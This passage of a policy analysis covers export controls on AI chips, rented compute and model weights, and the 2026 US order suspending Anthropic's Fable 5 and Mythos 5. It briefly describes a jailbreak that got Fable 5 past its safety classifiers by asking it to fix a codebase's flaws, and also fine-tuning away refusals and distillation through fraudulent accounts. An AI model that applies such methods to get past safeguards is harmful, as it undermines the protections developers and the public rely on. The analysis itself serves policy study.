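BIS's position is weakest on past rentals. It claims that the October 2023 control always covered a data center's main remote user, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier projects "contestable". An operator could fairly object that it had no warning, because BIS did not expressly apply the words "for an entity" to rental when it wrote them. BIS can respond that it wrote those words after its 2009 and 2014 advice. Katten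 recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing a violation.

A court may never settle these questions. The 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Many operators also have good reason not to sue, because they depend on BIS for their next shipment of chips.

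### Objections and replies

Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access before the rule came out, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia had a commercial interest because it sells the chips that these data centers buy, but its argument has some independent support from Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research. Shah, quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, expects a severe short-term shortage of computing power for Chinese companies but also a strong push to stop depending on American technology.

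The United States replies that banning chip sales achieves little if the same companies can rent the chips in nearby countries. Supporters can add that Chinese developers were already trying to replace American chips under the existing controls. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were rushing to reserve overseas capacity ahead of the rule. This suggests that they valued the access and couldn't easily replace it at home.

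Cloud companies' immediate complaint is the cost of investigating customers and the business they may lose. Shah thinks the burden has moved from chipmakers to cloud providers. Ming San Soong of MBSB Research expects sites in Malaysia that serve large American companies to be better placed than those that rely on Chinese AI customers.

Singapore's government says it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The Straits Times reports that Singapore's ministries are also asking Washington about "trusted access for Singapore companies", and describes the exemption for American companies as creating a two-tier market. Washington can point out that section 744.24 binds American and local operators equally when they rent to Chinese customers, but that doesn't help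 a Singapore operator that has no Chinese customers and is still waiting for chips.

Data center operators in Southeast Asia may already be waiting for servers. On 26 November, the Financial Times and other outlets reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, possibly only until operators learned how to get licenses. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm this, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). Analysts at Fitch Ratings expect data center investment across Asia-Pacific to slow and become more selective.

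Companies and governments can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS can then change the rule, but doesn't have to before the deadline for existing services four weeks later. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a summary from 3 December, cites no further guidance from BIS. Operators with Chinese customers therefore have to prepare their applications while the main questions about counting are still open.

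## Sending model weights and know-how abroad

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 2.4 terabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection can send that file abroad in a little over five hours without it passing through customs. The United States wrote an export control for such files in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. In October 2026, China proposed its own control, which would cover more models than the US rule did and much of the know-how behind them.

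### The former US control, 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule created control-list entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Sending such weights abroad generally required a license, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. A companion rule covered weights that a developer trained abroad on chips under US control.

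BIS exempted published weights. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese government research institute's translation of the rule, describes the target as certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS also left out closed models less powerful than the best published one, because a license requirement achieves little if foreigners can download a better model. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved.

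US export rules count material as published only if it is released without restriction, so a limited release might not have qualified. For example, a developer might give the weights only to approved applicants and forbid them to pass the file on.

No company had to apply for a 4E091 license, because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule before its compliance date. The November 2026 rule deleted both the 4E091 entry and its companion rule, according to Holland & Knight.

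### What the United States can still restrict

Unpublished weights in the United States probably remain subject to the EAR, in the catch-all class for items not named on the control list. Most exports in that class need no license, but BIS still restricts them by destination, recipient and use. A developer would need a license to send the weights to Iran, to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in certain countries. BIS can also require a license by notifying a company directly.

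The Commerce Department gave such a notice on 12 June 2026. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, it told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. (The next section covers the dispute over whether this power extends to hosted access.)

With 4E091 removed, a US developer could apparently sell an unpublished model to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a license, although it couldn't sell the same company a single H100. But few developers would risk this after June 2026, since BIS can impose a license requirement by letter as soon as it hears of the deal. A letter is faster to issue than a regulation, but it binds only the company that receives it and gives other developers little idea of what BIS will allow.

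### China's registration duty

China's Commerce Ministry publishes a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Other Chinese regulations require a license to export the restricted ones. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials review those exports, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the July 2025 edition. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US business to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

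On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the 23 would be bans and 17 would be license requirements. The bans would cover, for instance, certain tools that write malicious code and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

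The bans and license requirements are drafts, but a duty to register exports took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad
- lets someone abroad use a listed technology from China, for example by licensing model weights
- brings a listed technology in China under a foreign owner or controller
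- does anything else that the ministry specifies

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value of the export, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The requirement also covers exports that were under way but unfinished on 16 October. A company that signed a three-year licensing deal in 2025 may therefore have to register if it still has model updates to deliver.

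Registration is separate from applying for a license. ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which is hard because neither the list of technologies nor the list of activities is settled (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

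### The three tests in the Chinese draft

Under the draft, a company would need a license to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The FLOP threshold is the same as in 4E091. ChinaTalk traces the number to a 2023 US executive order and notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses it. The Chinese ministry said only that it had consulted international practice.

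"Core technology" covers more than 4E091 did. It includes weights, important versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A Chinese engineer who emails an unpublished training method to a partner in Paris could need a license even if the weights stay in Beijing.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, but four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The parameter test is therefore more likely than the compute test to affect Chinese developers soon.

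The top-ten test is the least predictable. The draft refers to rankings of overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, but it doesn't specify whose rankings count. A small model that came ninth in a ranking of training efficiency might need a license. Its status could also change after the developer signs a contract but before the developer delivers the weights.

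A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this entry can apply even if the data never leaves China. It exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. The Straits Times describes the two-trillion test as applying only to models trained on important data, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size as a separate trigger.

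### Why the two measures diverge

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. 4E091 would not have covered the weights, since the training compute is only one-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. But the company would need a license under the Chinese draft to send the weights to a customer abroad, because the model exceeds the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters.

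A model can be this large and still need relatively little training compute if it uses a mixture-of-experts design. The developer divides much of the network into many smaller parts, called experts. For each token, a component called a router selects a few experts, and the others do no work. The computer must hold all the parameters in memory, but it calculates with only the active ones. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token therefore counts only the active parameters:

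FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose that the Hangzhou model uses 95 billion parameters for each token, as the name of a real Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, suggests. The amount of training text is then:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) = about 35 trillion tokens

A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would need far more compute for the same text:

6 × 2.4 trillion × 35 trillion = about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

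The dense model would be over both thresholds, although it has the same number of parameters and has read the same text.

| Unpublished model | Training FLOP | Total parameters | Former US control | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 trillion | Not covered | License |
| Dense model of the same size | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion | Covered | License |
| Slightly smaller mixture-of-experts model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 trillion | Not covered | No license on size or compute |
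| The same smaller model, ranked in the global top ten | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 trillion | Not covered | License |

Neither number measures ability directly. A FLOP count understates the ability of mixture-of-experts models, which matters in China because developers who are short of chips favor this design. A count of total parameters avoids that problem but is easier to manipulate, since a developer can stay under the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion. The top-ten test would still cover such a model if it were strong, which is probably why the draft includes the test despite its vagueness.

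### What counts as an export

The Chinese ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets a foreign customer run the weights can be exporting the technology even if it keeps all its intellectual property. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers. The table shows how they apply to a model that meets one of the three tests.

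| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection between programs) | Not an export of the model |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Not an export of the model |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic license |
| A foreign customer receives unpublished weights | An export that needs a license |
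| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | An export that can qualify for an automatic license |
| They download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The Hangzhou company could therefore run its model on a server in China and sell the answers to a German carmaker without a license, but it would need a license to install the model in the carmaker's data center in Stuttgart. Installing it on a foreign company's cloud, such as Amazon's, would also be an export. The ministry mentions automatic licensing for the developer's own cloud and other situations where the risk is relatively controllable, but hasn't said whether Amazon's cloud would qualify.

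Neither country's controls cover weights that are already published. The United States did not require a license to publish a model, even under 4E091, but the Chinese draft would require one. The Chinese ministry says that companies could essentially export as soon as they file. It promises the same treatment when a Chinese company conducts joint research using foreign resources, helps write an international standard or has a chip made abroad.

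It is less clear whether a developer currently has to register before publishing a large model. An open license lets people abroad use the technology, which seems to match one of the four cases. The registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code sharing within a corporate group.

### How the Manus sale shaped the draft

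In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. Manus built AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the sale, and the country's main economic planning agency then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse the deal.

The Manus case exposed a gap in the export rules. A foreign company that buys a Chinese developer outright gains control of its weights, code and staff without a separate technology sale. Beijing stopped the deal through investment review, which doesn't involve an export license.

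In July 2026, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies on how to close this gap. Officials were also considering limits on foreign downloads of Chinese weights and on manufacturing Chinese-designed chips abroad. Some of the companies warned that stricter controls could slow China's own AI development.

The October announcement addresses the gap by requiring registration when technology in China comes under a foreign owner or controller. ChinaTalk concludes that similar deals would in future need an export license, even if the company moved abroad first. That reading is reasonable, but a company whose code and staff left years before the sale could argue that its technology was no longer "in China". Officials could respond that the earlier move was itself an export. National Law Review's *China’s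 Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also lists minority investments as an open question, since an investor may gain influence without control.

The draft treats downloads and foreign chipmaking more mildly than the July ideas did, offering automatic licenses for both. The companies' warnings may have contributed to the change, but the ministry hasn't explained it.

### After the comment period

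Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still discusses a proposal. Either law firm may have written its article some weeks before publication, so these dates don't prove that the catalogue was still pending.

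On this evidence, the Hangzhou company must register before it licenses its weights abroad but doesn't yet need a license under the new entries. It also has a reason to publish the weights before the catalogue changes, because the public-domain exclusion should then keep them outside the controls.

Chinese developers have continued to publish models. In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) described an open-weight release from China Telecom with 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Because the model is far smaller than two trillion parameters, its release is weak evidence of how officials will treat the largest models.

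### Whether controls can work on open weights

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to apply before publication. A court can order a website to remove a file, but it can't recover copies that people have already downloaded. Governments can still restrict chips, rented computing power, unpublished weights and training methods, or the sale of the company. China's draft would add a check just before publication.

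Governments still have a little control after a model's weights are published. A user would need at least 30 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the Hangzhou model's 2.4 terabytes of weights. Most people would therefore use a cloud company's copy, and a government could forbid cloud companies in its territory to offer the model. A ban would inconvenience ordinary users much more than a foreign military or a well-funded criminal group, which could run the model itself.

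The earlier restrictions also have gaps. A US chip license would not have stopped China Telecom from releasing its model, because the company did the main training on 8,192 Huawei chips. The US government also has no direct way to make a Chinese developer ask permission before publishing a model. The Chinese government does, so its license is the more useful tool if both governments want to keep a dangerous Chinese model off the internet.

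That license would do little more than give officials notice of a release if they approve every application automatically. But they could presumably start asking questions or refusing approval later without changing the three tests. That possibility may worry Chinese developers more than the draft's current terms.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before someone publishes, a constitutional limit that Chinese regulators do not face. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

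Model weights are a harder case for free-speech protection than source code, because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody can read two trillion numbers that way. The government could argue that it is regulating what the file makes a computer do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted a similar argument and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it agreed that the program was speech. Developers can answer that researchers do study weights directly and publish what they find.

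Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, the government must justify any refusal, and a court must review the refusal promptly. Ordinary export licensing fits these conditions badly because US law shields most export decisions from the usual court challenges.

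The speech argument is much weaker for a private sale. If a US developer sends unpublished weights to one foreign customer under a confidentiality agreement, it is delivering a product more than addressing the public. A US control limited to closed weights, as 4E091 was, would therefore be easier to defend than a rule requiring a license to publish weights.

### What restrictions would cost researchers

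Open weights let a university or a small company adapt a capable model without paying to train one. 聯合新聞網's *中美AI角力 美科企連署呼籲推動開放權重AI模型的發展* summarizes a July 2026 letter in which Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies made this argument. Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter. These companies have commercial reasons to favor open models, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. But researchers do need the weights, not just hosted access, to examine how a model works inside.

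Supporters of controls reply that attackers get the same freedom. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals, and the developer can't cut that user off. They can also point out that the Chinese draft doesn't restrict existing downloads or most smaller models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) sees the main risk for Indian businesses as being that they might get future releases late or only as a hosted service.

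The number of affected releases will probably grow. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, all well above China's two-trillion limit. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. If it raises the limit too slowly, researchers abroad will depend on automatic approval for models that are no longer unusually powerful.

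## Offering a hosted model to foreign users

A developer that hosts its own model can serve a customer in Berlin without sending the weights to Germany. Until June 2026, US developers generally assumed this needed no export license. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

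### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

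Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Its main demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A willful violation of US export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

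Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain what had created that risk. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards.

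The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a similar complaint from a senior official about the company's conduct.

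Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak method mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got past them might still get help only with routine security work. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

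The public evidence favors Anthropic on this technical point, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Officials also had a reason for caution that Anthropic's tests don't fully address. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, behind safeguards, and nobody could be sure within a few days that a better prompt wouldn't get further past them.

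### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model too. The approval therefore covered a Canadian analyst at an approved American power company but not a Canadian power company.

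Fable 5 remained under the order until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 no longer needed a license either, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to its other partners, including those abroad.

Lutnick based the withdrawal on undertakings from Anthropic. Cyber Security News (2026) paraphrases them as promises to:

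- look for security risks and report them
- work with the government on how to release current and future models
- disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to reserve computing power for their work. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often. When this happens, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

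Anthropic no longer needs a license, so these promises aren't license conditions. Breaking them would probably not violate the export regulations, but Commerce could respond with another letter. Lutnick had already reserved the right to change the license requirements in the 26 June letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Whether access is an export

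Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters the department had never used it before. The other lets BIS require a license by letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. BIS often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

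The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. A French engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights receives the technology itself, so giving her access is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that enforcing this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

An ordinary user sends prompts and gets answers but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this kind of use isn't a "release" of the model, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't reveal it. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

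Commerce's best reply is that a rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But most users aren't doing this, and the treatment of object code suggests that the mere possibility of copying isn't enough.

An answer could itself still be an export. US rules control information required to develop, produce or use certain items. If Mythos 5 gave a user in Shanghai an unpublished method for building a controlled chipmaking machine, Anthropic might have exported the method, though not the model. Rozenshtein thinks answers that help with cyberattacks could qualify too. This argument supports blocking particular answers. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters can't block those answers, and Lutnick didn't say in his letter which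 controlled items the models would help anyone make.

Under the regulations as written, using a hosted model is probably not an export of the model. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, could change that.

The order's worldwide reach is a further weakness. The military-intelligence provision applies to named countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered civilians in unlisted countries such as France. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's argument that if a jailbreak might expose dangerous capabilities, officials should stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good reason for a short emergency halt, but it doesn't show that Congress gave BIS the power to order one.

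The government might have tried its sanctions powers instead, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review, those powers are an even weaker basis, partly because the sanctions law protects "informational materials".

A court may not settle the matter soon. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the judge little to overturn. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't settle the matter either, because it regulates chips rather than models.

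### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

The letter required users to pass two tests, one for location and one for nationality. Green card holders count as Americans under these rules. The table shows how the letter's wording applies to five people.

| User | License needed under the order |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | No |
| Green card holder in Chicago | No |
| French citizen in Chicago on a work visa | Yes |
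| US citizen in Paris | Yes, because the destination is abroad |
| Canadian in Toronto who works for an American customer | Yes |

Anthropic could estimate a user's location from an internet address, although a virtual private network can disguise it. It could learn almost nothing about the user's citizenship from an email address and a payment card. A French citizen in Chicago may have an American bank account, phone number and employer.

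Asking for documents would have taken much longer than 90 minutes. Roughly half of Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship. Even a good automated check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If the company had 10 million foreign users and the check wrongly approved 1% of them, 100,000 people would have had access without an export license.

Business customers are harder still, because the developer often doesn't know who is using the model.

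| Route to the model | What the developer usually sees | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app | An account, a payment method and an internet address | The developer, if it asks for documents |
| Company subscription | The company and its staff accounts | The employer |
| API | The company whose software sends the requests | That company, if its own users have to register |
| Cloud platform | Often only the cloud customer | The cloud company and its customer |
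| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller, if it keeps records |

A legal-research company might use Anthropic's API to answer questions from 5,000 lawyers. Anthropic would see one customer, and that customer might never have checked any lawyer's nationality.

### What a deployer can prepare

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on users' nationality. Collecting every user's passport in advance would be expensive, and a leak would expose the passport details of millions of people. A more proportionate plan is to verify users only for the models most likely to be restricted, and to record the country of every business customer and its ultimate parent company.

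A developer offering a model through an API can require each customer to assign every end user a separate code. The developer can then tell the customer to cut off particular users without learning their names. Contracts with cloud companies and resellers need the same requirement, a ban on unapproved resale, and a deadline for acting on a government order. A deployer should test these arrangements before an emergency, because one reseller that ignores the order can keep the model available to users the developer doesn't know about.

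Employees need a separate check, mainly of who can access the weights, because that access is the most likely to be a deemed export. A company also has to avoid discriminating against non-citizens beyond what the export rules require. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that the company had made unlawful demands of some newly hired non-citizens during its export checks.

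The last precaution is a fallback model. The June order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a customer could move its work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. But software that depends on one model's style of answer may fail with another, so the customer has to test the replacement beforehand. A second model from the same developer would not help if a later order covered the whole company. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers would keep running, though it might be less capable.

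### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers turned away many foreign users before the government told them to. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July. A country list is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from signing up through an office in Singapore.

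Anthropic responded to this in September 2025 by adding an ownership test. It refuses companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary is therefore ineligible, although Singapore is a supported country. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

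Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin:

Shanghai company's economic share = 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%

The Dublin firm passes under this method. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm, so a reviewer who traces control instead would refuse it. Refusal is more likely because Anthropic's policy is aimed at control from unsupported regions.

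These are business policies, so a developer can change them without asking BIS. But the November 2026 rule gives some developers a legal reason to keep them. Katten notes that the rule applies beyond a data center's direct customers, so a US developer that serves a Chinese-owned customer from rented chips in Malaysia could create a licensing problem for the data center operator.

Determined users can get around both tests. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It said some of the access came through commercial resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic eventually detected the pattern, which suggests that monitoring account behavior can work better than relying on what customers say when they register.

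For models that are good at hacking, developers also check what a user intends to do. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, describes three levels of access that followed: a public model with standard limits, looser filters for defensive work, and a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, at the top. Anthropic's Glasswing program likewise limits Mythos 5 to chosen partners.

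Vetting of this kind addresses the danger better than a nationality rule, which could stop a German hospital's security team from using the model to look for flaws in its own systems while letting an American criminal use it to look for the same flaws. Vetting is slow, though, and it favors large organizations that a developer already knows over independent researchers who may be just as careful.

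### GPT-5.6 and releases agreed with Washington

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted the model to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first such request before a launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that officials would approve customers case by case.

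OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, not that officials had chosen them. OpenAI also said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to the German broadcaster DW. The government had dropped the limits by 8 July.

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance. Permission is not "required or granted", the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), because an executive order of 2 June forbids mandatory federal licensing of model releases. The order also called for a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release.

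OpenAI received no order and could legally have refused, but the Anthropic case had shown two weeks earlier what might follow a refusal. Kessler made this connection in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

### Protecting users and cutting them off

European officials objected mainly to the order's treatment of allies. Two days after the order, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Anthropic's shutdown initially affected Americans too, but on 26 June only US organizations regained access to Mythos 5.

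France's national advisory council on AI saw the case as a step toward making such cutoffs normal (French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026)). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out, according to it-daily's *Between outrage and political pressure*. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it mattered to allies because a hospital can't build an important service on a model that might suddenly disappear.

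There is still a strong case for keeping some power to stop a hosted model. If someone found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, a government might have only hours to prevent serious attacks. A host can withdraw its model in that time, which is impossible once the weights are published. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

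The June order probably prevented little misuse. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from several other models, including a Chinese one that the order couldn't affect. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The process made mistakes more likely because other departments didn't review the order, as Kessler confirmed. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, so an application to export a single shipment can get wider scrutiny than this worldwide ban did. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that would bring a model under export controls. Every developer would then at least know where the limit was.

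Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a related standard for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on added ability and range of attacks. It might score higher on ease of use, because it needed little more than a request to fix code. A government that adopted such a scale would still have to decide which score justifies a shutdown, and whether the developer's own tests are good enough evidence.

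Allied users can't fully protect themselves by contract, because a US company will obey a US export order regardless of the contract's terms. A contract can still give a customer a refund, some warning or help moving to another model. An agreement between governments could exempt allied users or guarantee them notice. Without one, the June order gives European governments a reason to pay for domestic models, even somewhat worse ones. The Decoder reports that some European experts want contracts and trade policy to secure access to American models, while others want large joint investment in European ones.

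## Meeting a government's rules on its suppliers

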